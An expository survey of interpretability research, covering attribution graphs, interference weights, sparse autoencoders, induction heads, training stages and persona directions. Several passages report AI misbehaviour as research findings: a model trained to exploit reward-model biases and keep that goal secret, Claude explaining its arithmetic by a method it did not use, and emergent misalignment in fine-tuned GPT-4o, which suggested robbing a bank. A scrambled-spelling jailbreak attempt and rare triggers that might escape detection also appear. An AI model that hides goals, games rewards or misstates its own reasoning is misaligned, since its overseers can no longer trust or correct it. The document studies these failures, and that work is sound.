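Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it continued with "Austin". The model could have memorised an association between the two cities or identified the state first, and the attribution graph contained both routes. In one, Dallas features connected directly to "Austin". In the other, the Dallas supernode activated a Texas supernode, the word "capital" activated a "say a capital" supernode, and these two together activated "say Austin".

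Because the graph describes the replacement model, the researchers tested it by intervening on the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, "say a capital" hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model continued with words that were not capitals.

They then replaced the intermediate step, Texas, with California. They traced the same prompt with Oakland instead of Dallas to find a group of California features. When they went back to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas group and activated the California group, the model answered "Sacramento".

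This resembles an interchange intervention. The simple algorithm "find the state, then name its capital" predicts Sacramento when someone sets the state to California, and the model gave that answer. But a standard interchange copies activations from one run to another, and here the researchers chose how strongly to activate the new features. They had to activate them more strongly when the replacement was not a US state, which suggests that such features fit less naturally into this mechanism.

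### Grouping by hand

The account that runs from Dallas through Texas to Austin is already a coarse-graining, because it treats all the features in the Texas supernode as one variable. One of those features responds to law and government in Texas, but only the Texas part matters for this prompt. On a prompt about legislation, researchers might group the same feature with others about law. A supernode is therefore part of the explanation of one prompt and isn't necessarily a lasting part of the model.

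Researchers need supernodes because single features are often too specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them. They found none, and features became more specific as the transcoder grew. The group "say 'during'" may describe the model better than any single feature in it.

The method calculates the connections between variables, but people decide which features to group into each variable. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping by clustering features with similar outputs or similar connections, but no method gave all the groups they needed. They did not measure how coherent their groups were, and left readers to judge. They also did not measure how much of the model's behaviour the simplified diagrams explain, partly because the diagrams omit uninteresting but necessary features,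 such as those that indicate a prompt is about mathematics.

The interventions are the main check on the groupings. Lindsey and colleagues settled on their labels and supernodes before measuring the effects, so they couldn't redraw a group to fit the result. But intervening on a whole group tests only its combined effect, and could succeed even if half the features did nothing. The researchers also often had to push features to negative values, because setting them to zero changed too little. The design of the experiment guarantees some of the direct effects between features, and the researchers regard changes in the model's output as the best evidence.

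Ameisen and colleagues ran broader tests on the 18-layer model. They ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and compared the effects on other features with the influence each graph predicted. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean the graph put the effects in the right order. They also made the same changes to the original model and its local copy. The two responded similarly one layer later, but the differences grew with every further layer.

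The coarse description is better supported than the detailed graph beneath it, because suppressing a whole supernode usually had roughly the expected effect, while precise predictions about distant features were poor. The tests don't show that other groupings would fail. Méloux and colleagues found thousands of incompatible explanations with perfect scores in tiny networks, so a stricter test would compare each set of supernodes with alternative groupings.

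### Mechanisms with a wider reach

Some mechanisms in Claude 3.5 Haiku seem to serve many prompts. Lindsey and colleagues asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Each prompt's graph had one group of features for smallness, another for opposites, and a third for the language. Of the 27 features in the groups that the languages shared, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only ten had enough influence to remain in all three pruned graphs.

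The researchers could change the operation, the word and the language separately. When they replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in the right language each time, though they had to set the features to six times their normal strength. Languages also shared features beyond these prompts. The researchers translated paragraphs on many topics and divided the number of features active in both versions by the number active in either. The overlap was largest in the middle layers, and larger in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in the 18-layer model. The model still favours English in some ways, since the shared features connect more strongly to English words.

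Another mechanism makes the model decline to answer by default. A group of "can't answer" features receives input from features that are active in any conversation between a human and the assistant. If the question is about someone well known, such as Michael Jordan, features for familiar names and known answers suppress this group. The invented name Michael Batkin does not activate those suppressing features, so the model answers that it has no record of him. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features anyway, the model made up a sport for him.

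The same mechanism helps explain a real error. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write. His name had weakly activated the "known answer" features, although the model did not have the answer. The explanation is incomplete, because activating the features for unknown names was not enough to make the model decline the question about Michael Jordan.

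Lindsey and colleagues also studied a model that other researchers had trained to exploit biases in reward models and to keep this goal secret. Reward models score a model's answers during training. A feature for these biases was active in all 100 of their short test conversations, whatever the topic. When they kept the text but removed the conversation format, it was active in only one. The goal seemed to have become part of the assistant character. One of the biases was a preference for poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. On one prompt, suppressing the bias features cut the probability that the model would begin such a verse from about 48% to 12%.

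But a short description of what a model does can misstate how the model does it. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along parallel paths. One path estimates that the sum is near 92, another determines that the last digit is 5, and together they give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it produced the method taught in school, adding the ones and carrying the 1. Someone who had seen only the model's answers and explanation might have believed it.

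### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their case studies from these successes, and thought that even in those cases they had described only a small fraction of the mechanisms. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath report that researchers from five organisations later replicated and extended the method.

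The largest transcoder trained on Claude 3.5 Haiku had a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%, which is one measure of what is missing. Pruning the graphs removes more, and Ameisen and colleagues score each graph's completeness by how much of the input to its important nodes comes from features still in the graph. For one prompt about an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes scored 0.87, one with 55 nodes scored 0.70, and one with 27 nodes, small enough to read at a glance, scored 0.58.

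The graphs also don't explain attention patterns, because the method holds them fixed. When the model answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced its answer, "B", to a feature on the correct option, but it did not show how the model had used attention to pick that option. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extends the graphs to explain attention patterns in terms of pairs of interacting features. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* introduces a newer method that identifies the signals that cause attention between two tokens. It needs only one forward pass and no replacement model, but like the graphs, it explains only one prompt at a time.

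Unusual inputs are especially hard to trace. Ameisen and colleagues gave a model a request for password-stealing software, written with scrambled spelling and capitals. The model refused, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so they couldn't find out what had triggered the refusal. People write prompts like this on purpose to try to get around a model's safety training. Lindsey and colleagues concluded that if their method found no problem in a model, that would be only modest evidence that the model was safe.

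### Why the graphs don't add up to a whole model

Combining many attribution graphs would not give a complete description of the model. The influence of one feature on another includes the factor a_s, which is zero whenever the source feature is inactive, so a graph omits mechanisms that its prompt didn't use. Even a million graphs could miss a mechanism if none of their prompts triggered it. Feature splitting can also make the same mechanism look different in two graphs.

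One alternative is to leave out a_s and study the weights between features, which are the same for every prompt. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, most of the connections among features active on addition problems made sense, but elsewhere many of the largest weights connected unrelated features. These are interference weights, which exist only because features share dimensions.

Interference arises, for example, when a small network stores five features in a two-dimensional space as arrows pointing to the corners of a pentagon. If the network only has to reproduce its input, each feature should have a weight of 1 to itself and 0 to the others. But the weight between two features depends on the angle between their arrows, so each feature also gets a weight of 0.31 to its two neighbours and −0.81 to the other two. Of the 25 weights, the five that connect features to themselves are useful and the other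 20 are interference.

In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah and colleagues studied larger versions of this network. Their first model squeezed 100 features, each active 2% of the time, into 20 dimensions and then tried to recover them:

**x**′ = ReLU(WᵀW**x** + **b**)

**x** is the list of feature strengths, W compresses it, Wᵀ expands it again, **b** is an offset and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The table U = WᵀW contains the 10,000 effective weights between features. Only the 100 weights that connect a feature to itself belong to the intended computation. To tell real weights from interference, the researchers set each weight to zero and measured how the network's error changed. Removing a real weight raises the error, while removing an interference weight leaves it unchanged or lowers it.

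They also trained a second network from a different random start. The real weights were positive in both, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. Anthropic had seen the same pattern in 2023 when it compared features from two small language models, which suggests that interference weights occur in real models too.

In this first network, real weights were mostly larger than interference weights, so a researcher could simply ignore the small ones. Real models are less convenient. The researchers therefore built a second toy model, which had to approximate a more complicated computation:

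**y** = ReLU(A**x** + **v**)

A is a random table of weights in which features connect only within eight separate blocks, and **v** is a constant offset of −0.1. With 128 features in 16 dimensions, the real and interference weights overlapped in size, as they had in the language models. These networks stopped resembling the language models in this way when the researchers trained them to completion.

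Testing every weight by removing it would be impractical in a large model. The 30 million features in the transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku form 900 trillion ordered pairs. Cheaper methods look at how often and how strongly features are active together. Ameisen and colleagues, for example, multiply the weight V_st between two features by a factor that depends on their activations:

adjusted weight = V_st × E[a_s a_t] / E[a_t]

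E is the average over a large sample of text. In the 18-layer model, this adjustment removed many unrelated connections from a feature for naming games. But it shrinks any connection between features that are rarely active together, even when one feature always suppresses the other. The default of declining to answer depends on this kind of suppression. Like any average, the adjustment could also hide a rare trigger.

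Olah and colleagues think alignment researchers can quite likely ignore interference weights, because training did not produce them for a purpose, but they are not fully convinced. These weights are still part of the model, and one hypothesis is that they help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network fail. A guarantee about every input would have to cover adversarial examples too.

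### When features miss the concept

Both the graphs and the weights between features depend on having the right features. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether the features in sparse autoencoders are good enough for a practical task, detecting prompts in which the user wants help with something harmful. They trained classifiers on 4,046 prompts for Google's Gemma 2 9B and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources. The test prompts included harmful requests disguised in new ways and harmless requests that looked harmful, such as an instruction to repeat a dangerous-sounding text in capitals.

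An ordinary linear probe on the residual stream did best on new kinds of prompt. Its AUROC was 0.999, meaning that it would give a random harmful prompt a higher score than a random harmless one 99.9% of the time. The researchers had expected a classifier based on a few interpretable features to do best, because it would have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns. Single autoencoder features did much worse than the probe and couldn't fit the training data. Classifiers that used about 20 features could fit it, but they were less accurate than the probe on the new prompts. Further training of the autoencoder on conversations closed only about half the gap.

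The autoencoder had also lost relevant information. A linear probe trained on its reconstruction of the activations scored about 0.04 to 0.05 lower on the new prompts, but less than 0.003 lower on familiar ones. The features did help by revealing that only the harmless training prompts contained questions, an accidental difference that the team then removed. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found simpler ways to spot such differences, and in their tests autoencoder features seldom beat ordinary probes.

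In an online discussion of the DeepMind results, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected that the experiment did not test how well autoencoders decompose a model. He argued that even a perfect dictionary might not produce classifiers that work better on new prompts. Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, replied that such a large gap still meant the autoencoder had failed to find the right concept, either because it was a poor autoencoder or because harmful intent isn't a basic concept in the model. He added that he based his view on several failed applications, not just this one. The team gave autoencoder research a lower priority, and *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) explains its later change of strategy.

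If harmful intent isn't a basic concept, it may be a larger-scale variable that combines many features, much as a sum combines the activations of two neurons. Researchers could then measure it without first listing those features. But a probe for this variable can score highly even if the model doesn't use the variable to decide what to do.

More recent evidence also suggests that the dictionaries themselves are poor. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data built from known features. Three of the four leading designs tested recovered only 7–9% of those features, even though they explained about 71% of the variance. A dictionary can therefore account for most of a model's activity and still divide it up wrongly, and a grouping of its features would inherit the mistake.

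Ameisen and colleagues note that researchers can build the same graphs from a model's own neurons instead of a dictionary, although in their tests neurons were substantially harder to interpret than transcoder features. Cammarata and colleagues now dispute that neurons are hard to interpret. If they are right, researchers could trace the model itself instead of a replacement model, but they would still have to decide which neurons to group together.

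## What training reveals about large-scale structure

An attribution graph describes a model after training. Researchers can also study how the model changed during training, because developers often save copies of the weights at different moments, called checkpoints. If much of the model's behaviour changes around one checkpoint, researchers can look for the mechanism that formed at the same time.

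### Induction heads

The best-known case is a pair of attention heads that continue patterns from earlier in the text. Suppose a model is reading a novel about a family called the Dursleys, and the name consists of the tokens "D", "urs" and "leys". The second time the model reaches "urs", it can predict the next token in three steps:

1. At every position, a head in an earlier layer copies in information about the previous token. The first "leys" therefore carries the information that it came after "urs".
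2. A head in a later layer searches for positions that came after the current token, "urs", and finds the first "leys".
3. The later head copies the token it has found, which makes "leys" more likely as the next token.

The later head is the induction head. If token B followed token A earlier in the text, the heads make the model more likely to predict B the next time A appears. This works for any two tokens, even in random sequences, so the heads are not relying on a memorised list of common phrases.

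Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied when induction heads form in 34 transformers. They also measured in-context learning, which is how much a model's predictions improve as it reads more of a text, by comparing its loss on the 50th and 500th tokens. The difference was less than 0.15 nats (the unit of loss) early in training, rose to about 0.4 nats between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and then stayed there. At 0.4 nats, the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th.

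The loss curve had a small bump, where the loss briefly fell faster, during the period when induction heads formed. The loss is an average over many different tokens, so a change has to affect many of them to be visible. Learning arithmetic, for example, would make almost no difference to the curve.

The timing could be a coincidence, or both changes could have a common cause. For instance, the models might have just learned to combine information across layers, which would help with many things besides induction. Olsson and colleagues therefore did two experiments. In the first, they changed the architecture so that each head could mix in information from the previous token. This makes induction possible in a single layer, when it normally needs two. Ordinary one-layer transformers don't form induction heads, and their loss curves have no bump. With this change, one-layer models developed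 in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier.

In the second experiment, the researchers removed individual heads from small models. In models that had only attention layers, nearly all in-context learning came from the induction heads. They didn't do this with their largest models and had only about 15 checkpoints for each, so the evidence there is mostly that induction heads formed around the same time as in-context learning improved.

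The models' new mistakes also fit the explanation. The opening of the first Harry Potter book mentions "Mrs Dursley" twice before it mentions "Mrs Potter". After the bump, models were worse at predicting "Potter" there, because they expected "Dursley" again.

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found a formula for when the heads form:

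N ≈ 574,000 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

N is the number of training tokens the model has seen by then, B is the number of passages it processes per weight update, and C is the length of each passage in tokens. With passages of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives about 46 million tokens for batches of 16 passages and about 410 million for batches of 512. In models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, the predictions had a correlation of 0.986 with the observed values, and model size made no significant difference.

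This is a macroscopic law that predicts when a microscopic mechanism will appear, without using any information about the weights. It does not hold for all data, since induction heads did not form when passages had 16 tokens or fewer, or when only 30% of passages repeated a pair of tokens.

How much induction heads explain also depends on how in-context learning is defined. Olsson and colleagues measured the general improvement in a model's predictions over a long text. Aoyama and colleagues cite later work that found that a different set of heads, called function vector heads, lets models learn a new task from a few examples in the prompt.

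### A scaling law built from skills

Olah speculated that induction heads might be typical. Each circuit would reduce the loss by some amount, and larger models would do better because they had room for more circuits. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, had turned a similar idea into a formula. They wanted to explain why a model's average loss falls smoothly with size although particular abilities often appear suddenly. They made three assumptions:

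- Predicting text requires many separate skills and pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta. A model has either learned a quantum or not.
- Models learn the most useful quanta first.
- The frequency with which quanta are used follows a power law. The *k*-th most common one is needed with probability p_k = k^−(α+1) / ζ(α+1), where ζ(α+1) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

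In the simplest version, each prediction also depends on only one skill, and learning that skill reduces the loss on such predictions from *b* to *a*. After a model has learned *n* skills, its average loss is

L_n = a(p₁ + … + p_n) + b(p_{n+1} + p_{n+2} + …)

Because the probabilities add up to 1, this is the same as

L_n = a + (b − a)(p_{n+1} + p_{n+2} + …)

An integral gives a good approximation of the remaining sum. The integral of k^−(α+1) from *n* to infinity is n^−α / α, so

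L_n ≈ a + (b − a) / (α ζ(α+1)) × n^−α

The loss that further learning could remove, L_n − a, is therefore proportional to n^−α.

If α is 0.5, the most common skill is needed for 38% of predictions, the second for 14% and the third for 7%. A model with the 100 most common skills lacks the one it needs 7.6% of the time, and a model with the 400 most common lacks it 3.8% of the time. Quadrupling the number of skills halves the remaining loss, because 4^−0.5 is ½. The model learns each skill suddenly, but the loss curve looks smooth because the 101st skill affects only about one prediction in 2,700.

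The same reasoning gives scaling laws for model size and data. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, quadrupling the parameters also halves the remaining loss. If a model needs to see a fixed number of examples of each skill to learn it, the number of skills it can learn from D examples is proportional to D^(1/(α+1)). The remaining loss is then proportional to D^(−α/(α+1)), so with α = 0.5, halving the remaining loss takes eight times the data.

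Michaud and colleagues first tested this on an artificial task with 500 subtasks, whose frequencies followed a power law. For each subtask, the network had to output whether three particular digits in a string of 100 zeros and ones added up to an odd number. The average loss fell smoothly, but networks learned each subtask suddenly, roughly from most to least frequent. This showed that the mechanism can produce a scaling law when the data has the right structure.

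The results are less clear for real text. "The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" compares seven models from Pythia, a family of open language models trained on the same data. The loss of the six smallest followed a power law with an exponent of 0.083, so halving the loss takes about 4,200 times as many parameters. The largest model didn't fit the curve. For some tokens, the loss dropped at one particular model size, but for most it improved at several sizes. If the paper's theory that models learn discrete skills is right, most predictions depend on several skills, as many biological traits depend on several genes.

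Later work has found other problems. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the model predicts the exponent for parameters accurately but usually underestimates the one for training steps. The paper also proposes a "Domino" model, in which some skills start to develop only when others are complete. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) notes that the quanta that researchers find often don't correspond to skills people would recognise, and that the theory ignores how skills build on one another. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites evidence from checkpoints that language models learn component tasks before the tasks that combine them, which would mean that frequency alone can't determine the order of learning.

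Researchers still find the theory useful. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) uses it to explain why an architecture that can express more kinds of computation should improve faster with scale. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses it to explain why enlarging a model helps less when new training text is scarce, since rereading the same text provides no new rare skills. But a smooth power law is weak evidence that a model consists of separate skills, because the Domino model also predicts power laws.

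### Finding stages without knowing what to look for

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, starts from the shape of the loss around a network's weights rather than from skills, as the quantisation model does. In most networks, many different settings of the weights give the same behaviour. The theory's central quantity, the local learning coefficient (λ), measures how tightly the data constrain the weights.

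A network with only two weights, w₁ and w₂, is enough to show the idea. Suppose training has reached a minimum of the loss at w₁ = w₂ = 0. The coefficient depends on the area of nearby settings whose loss is within ε of that minimum, and on how fast this area shrinks as ε does:

- If the loss rises as w₁² + w₂², these settings form a disc with area πε. Reducing ε to a hundredth reduces the area to a hundredth, and λ is 1.
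- If the loss rises as w₁² and w₂ has no effect, they form a strip with a width of 2√ε. The area falls only to a tenth, and λ is ½.
- If the loss rises as w₁⁴ and w₂ has no effect, the area falls only to about a third, and λ is ¼.

In general, for very small ε, the volume of such settings is approximately

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

where c is a constant and m is another property of the landscape, equal to 1 in these examples. A weight that the data fully constrain adds ½ to λ, and an unused weight adds nothing. So λ is roughly half the effective number of parameters. It isn't a measure of steepness, since a loss of 100w₁² gives the same λ as a loss of w₁².

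There is a theoretical reason to expect sudden changes in λ. In Bayesian learning, which weighs up all possible settings of the weights, the preferred solution is approximately the one with the lowest value of

n × loss + λ log n

where *n* is the number of training examples. Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.50 and a λ of 7, and a more complex one has a loss of 0.48 and a λ of 8.5. After 100 examples, the simple solution scores 82 and the complex one 87, so the simple one is preferable. After 1,000 examples, the scores are 548 and 539, and the complex one has taken over.

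*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) works out such a case exactly. A small network that stores features as the corners of a pentagon can lower its loss by switching to a hexagon. The switch fixes three previously free weights, so λ rises by 3/2, from 7 to 8.5. But real networks learn by gradient descent, and how far the Bayesian theory applies to them is still an open question.

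Nobody can calculate λ exactly for a large transformer. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) introduced a way to estimate it. A program repeatedly makes small, partly random changes to the weights, with a pull back towards their original values, and records how much the loss rises on average:

estimated λ = nβ × (average loss nearby − loss at the checkpoint)

The constant nβ controls how strongly the program favours settings with a low loss. If many nearby settings work equally well, the program finds them easily and the estimate is low.

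In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) applied this method to checkpoints from throughout the training of a two-layer language model with 3 million parameters. They used plateaus in the estimate to divide training into five stages, then looked for what had changed in each.

| Stage | Training steps | Main change |
|---|---|---|
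| 1 | 0 to 900 | The model learns which token usually follows the current one. |
| 2 | 900 to 6,500 | It starts to use the position of tokens and learns common phrases. |
| 3 | 6,500 to 8,500 | Heads that copy information about the previous token develop. |
| 4 | 8,500 to 17,000 | Induction heads form, and in-context learning appears. |
| 5 | 17,000 to 50,000 | The researchers found no significant change. |

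The plateaus therefore marked real changes, including the formation of the induction circuit, although the method uses no information about circuits. Training runs from other random initializations went through similar stages. The researchers expected the method to detect only "macroscopic" changes and acknowledged that it may have missed smaller ones.

The boundaries between stages are less sharp than the table suggests. The heads of the induction circuit began to work together in the second stage, before the model's output or attention patterns changed measurably. The third stage is hard to explain because λ fell during it, as if the model were becoming simpler, while the standard theory describes transitions in which λ rises. Hoogland and colleagues showed that changes in λ coincide with changes in structure, but left the question of whether one causes the other to future work.

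*Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) uses the same theory to predict that a training example's influence on a model changes over time and peaks at the transitions between stages.

### A body plan that forms during training

A single number such as λ can indicate when a model changes, but not how it is organised. To study this organisation, *Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) measures how each of the 16 attention heads in the same 3-million-parameter model contributes to particular predictions.

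Suppose a program makes many small random changes to the weights of one head. Some of these changes make the model worse overall. If they damage its prediction of "leys" after "urs" more than they damage the average prediction, the head supports that prediction. If they damage it less, or even improve it, the head tends to suppress it. The researchers call this measure the susceptibility:

χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L)

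Cov is the covariance over the random changes, φ is the rise in overall loss due to the head, ℓ is the loss on the chosen token, and L is the average loss. A negative χ means the head supports the prediction. Each token in its context gets 16 values of χ, one for each head. The researchers then used UMAP, a method for plotting high-dimensional data, to map the tokens so that those with similar values are close together.

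Early in training, the map was long and thin, with tokens that most heads supported at one end and tokens that most heads suppressed at the other. At step 900, this axis accounted for 98.8% of the variation. Between steps 9,000 and 17,500, as the induction circuit formed, the map became thicker. Tokens that continued an earlier pattern gathered along one side, which the researchers called the belly, and word endings gathered along the back.

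The researchers also found a structure nobody had noticed before, a "spacing fin" made up of spaces and line breaks that follow other spaces. The further out a token is on the fin, the more spaces come before it, in some cases hundreds. The model seems to count these spaces, but they don't know how. The counting may be spread over many attention heads, which would make it hard to find by looking for a small circuit.

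In models trained from four different random initializations, the heads that performed a given function differed, but the maps had much the same layout. Large-scale structure may therefore be more consistent across models than small-scale structure. Gurnee and colleagues had found few matching neurons in a similar comparison of GPT-2 models.

But the points on this map are tokens, not parts of the network. A fin means that the model treats certain tokens distinctively, and there may be no corresponding region in its weights. The four models also learned from the same kind of text, so some of the shared layout could come from the text. The researchers warn that UMAP can distort large distances, and that the fin is probably prominent partly because of how their model splits text into tokens.

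In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a clustering method that resembles the normalised cut, rather than relying on the drawing. They applied it to the susceptibilities of 780,000 tokens in Pythia-14M, a model with 14 million parameters, and found 510 clusters. One contained variable names, such as "h", "u" and "y", that follow a multiplication sign. Asterisks belonged to different clusters depending on whether they meant multiplication or marked emphasis. About half of the clusters matched a sparse autoencoder feature from a slightly larger model, so two very different methods found some of the same structure.

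The clusters also remained coherent in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. But when Gordon and colleagues ran the clustering directly on larger models, they found only 241 to 358 clusters. Larger models may have less distinct clusters, or the random sampling may work less well on them. Nobody has yet shown that the method works on the largest commercial models.

If susceptibilities measure how a model's structure responds to its data, researchers should be able to choose data that produce a particular structure. *Patterning* (2026) tests this in a small language model. Giving some of the training data more or less weight sped up or delayed the formation of structures such as the induction circuit. This is stronger evidence than a map of the model's structure alone, because it shows that changing the data changes how the model develops. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) applies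 susceptibilities to reward models with billions of parameters to try to remove their biases.

Another kind of large-scale structure is the division of work between layers. *Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* (2026) tracks how this division develops in a transformer trained on artificial data with a known hierarchy. At first, the model uses only the previous token or two, and only its first layers are active. Gradually, the middle layers begin to hold the most abstract information, and the second half of the network uses it to refine the prediction. Researchers have observed a similar arrangement in ordinary language models, but in the artificial setting they can calculate every statistic the model could have learned from.

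### Larger models and hidden changes

Most of the clear stages in training have been observed in very small models. Hoogland and colleagues expected changes in larger models to be more gradual, and evidence from a model with a billion parameters supports this.

Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, studied how Pythia-1B learned to match brackets, a skill it acquired gradually and never mastered. They used interventions to identify a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads and MLP layers that tracks open brackets and determines which one to close next. Removing the information about open brackets from the components that write it reduced accuracy from 61.4% to 14.8%, while removing random information of the same size left accuracy at around 60%.

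They then compared the circuit with the shape of the loss at 154 checkpoints. As a component became more or less important to the task, the steepness of the loss around its weights tended to change in the same direction, with a median correlation of 0.51. Much of this was a trend across the whole model, so it gave little information about any particular component. The match between steepness and importance was much weaker for brackets in natural text.

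Adding up measurements of single parts could also be misleading. The eight heads in the first layer can partly replace one another, so removing all of them at once did far more damage than the sum of removing each one separately. The sum of their steepness measures had a correlation of 0.71 with the sum of their individual effects, but only 0.03 with the effect of removing the whole group.

Ji and colleagues also found a problem with the usual way of estimating λ. In Pythia-1B, the random changes moved each weight by several times its typical size, which altered the model's predictions, so the estimates describe a much wider region than the immediate surroundings of the trained model. They may still measure something useful. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) studied Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and found that those with higher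 estimates were harder to compress without raising their loss. This is expected if λ measures complexity, although its true value is unknown for models of this size.

A gradual change in average loss can also consist of many sudden changes at different times. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for such changes by splitting changes in loss along separate directions in weight space and grouping examples whose loss changed in similar ways. In both arithmetic and English text, they found sudden improvements that were not visible in the overall loss curve.

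*Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) describes models that gradually build internal features with no visible benefit, then suddenly master the whole task. Someone who tracked only performance would date the internal change too late.

Induction heads are visible in the loss curve because so many predictions depend on them. A mechanism that responds to a rare trigger would barely affect the average loss, and it probably wouldn't show up in estimates of λ either, because they use the same average. Grouping examples by how their loss changes during training could reveal the mechanism, but only if the examples included the trigger.

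## Traits and personas as whole-model variables

Training shapes a model's character as well as its skills. It can make a model more flattering, cautious or hostile, and such traits affect the model's answers on almost any subject. If a single number inside the model tracked a trait, and changing the number changed the trait, that number would be a summary variable for the whole model. Researchers have proposed many candidates since 2023.

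### From examples to a direction

The usual recipe starts with two sets of responses, one in which the model shows the trait and one in which it doesn't. Researchers average the activations in each set and subtract:

**v** = (mean activation with the trait) − (mean activation without it)

Suppose a layer has two neurons, with mean activations of (2, 1) in flattering responses and (0, 1) in other responses. The difference is **v** = (2, 0). To measure flattery in a new response, researchers project its activation **h** onto this direction:

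score = (**h** · **v**) / |**v**|

For **h** = (1.5, 3), the score is (1.5 × 2 + 3 × 0) / 2 = 1.5, which is closer to the flattering average of 2 than to the other average of 0. The second neuron can vary with the topic without changing the score. To change the trait, researchers steer the model by adding a multiple of **v** to the activation. Adding half of **v** to **h** gives (2.5, 3) and raises the score to 2.5. Subtracting three quarters of **v** from **h** gives (0, 3) and lowers the score to 0.

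The recipe picks up every difference between the two sets, so if the flattering responses were also longer, **v** would partly measure length. Steering can also mislead, because a large push moves activations to values that no text would produce. If adding 10**v** makes a model flatter everyone, the direction can cause flattery, but the model may normally produce flattery in some other way. The evidence that the model normally uses this direction is stronger if the score also rises when the model flatters people without steering, and if removing the direction stops the flattery.

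Researchers had already steered models with differences like this, but Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, turned the idea into a research programme. They proposed studying patterns of activity across whole populations of neurons, rather than individual neurons or circuits, an approach they called top-down. To find a direction for a concept such as morality, they asked a model how much of it various texts contained. For a process such as lying, they compared a task that required it with one that didn't. They reported directions for honesty, power-seeking, emotion and several other concepts. Using the honesty direction to make a model more honest raised its accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, by 18.1 percentage points.

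### Emergent misalignment

The most striking evidence for a variable of this kind was found by accident. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they gave it a short further round of training on a narrower set of examples, in this case 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, which the researchers called emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It did not appear when the code was secure, or when the examples presented insecure code as educational, so the insecure code alone can't have caused it.

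*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) found the same effect in models trained on incorrect advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. After training on bad advice about cars, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. The team also rewarded a reasoning model, o3-mini, for wrong answers. It became misaligned too, although a reward carries far less information than a written example. The researchers took this as a sign that training was drawing on something the model already contained. In their written reasoning, some of the retrained models mentioned taking on another identity, such as a "bad boy" persona.

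To find out what had changed inside GPT-4o, the team used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features:

1. They gave the original and retrained models 44 test questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, and recorded how strongly each feature was active.
2. They selected the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most.
3. They steered the original model with each of these and kept the ten that caused the most misalignment while leaving at least 90% of answers coherent.
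4. They subtracted these ten features from the retrained models, which reduced misalignment.

The feature with the strongest effect, which the researchers called the "toxic persona" feature, responds to quotations from morally questionable characters and to prompts that try to bypass a model's safety training by giving it a new persona. In their main comparison, the increase in this feature's activity separated every misaligned model from every aligned one. Several of the other nine features concern sarcasm.

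In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated this kind of analysis on four open models. Steering with single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models and brought misaligned models almost back to their original rates. They then searched a million web documents for text linked to these features and found many stories about villains and domination.

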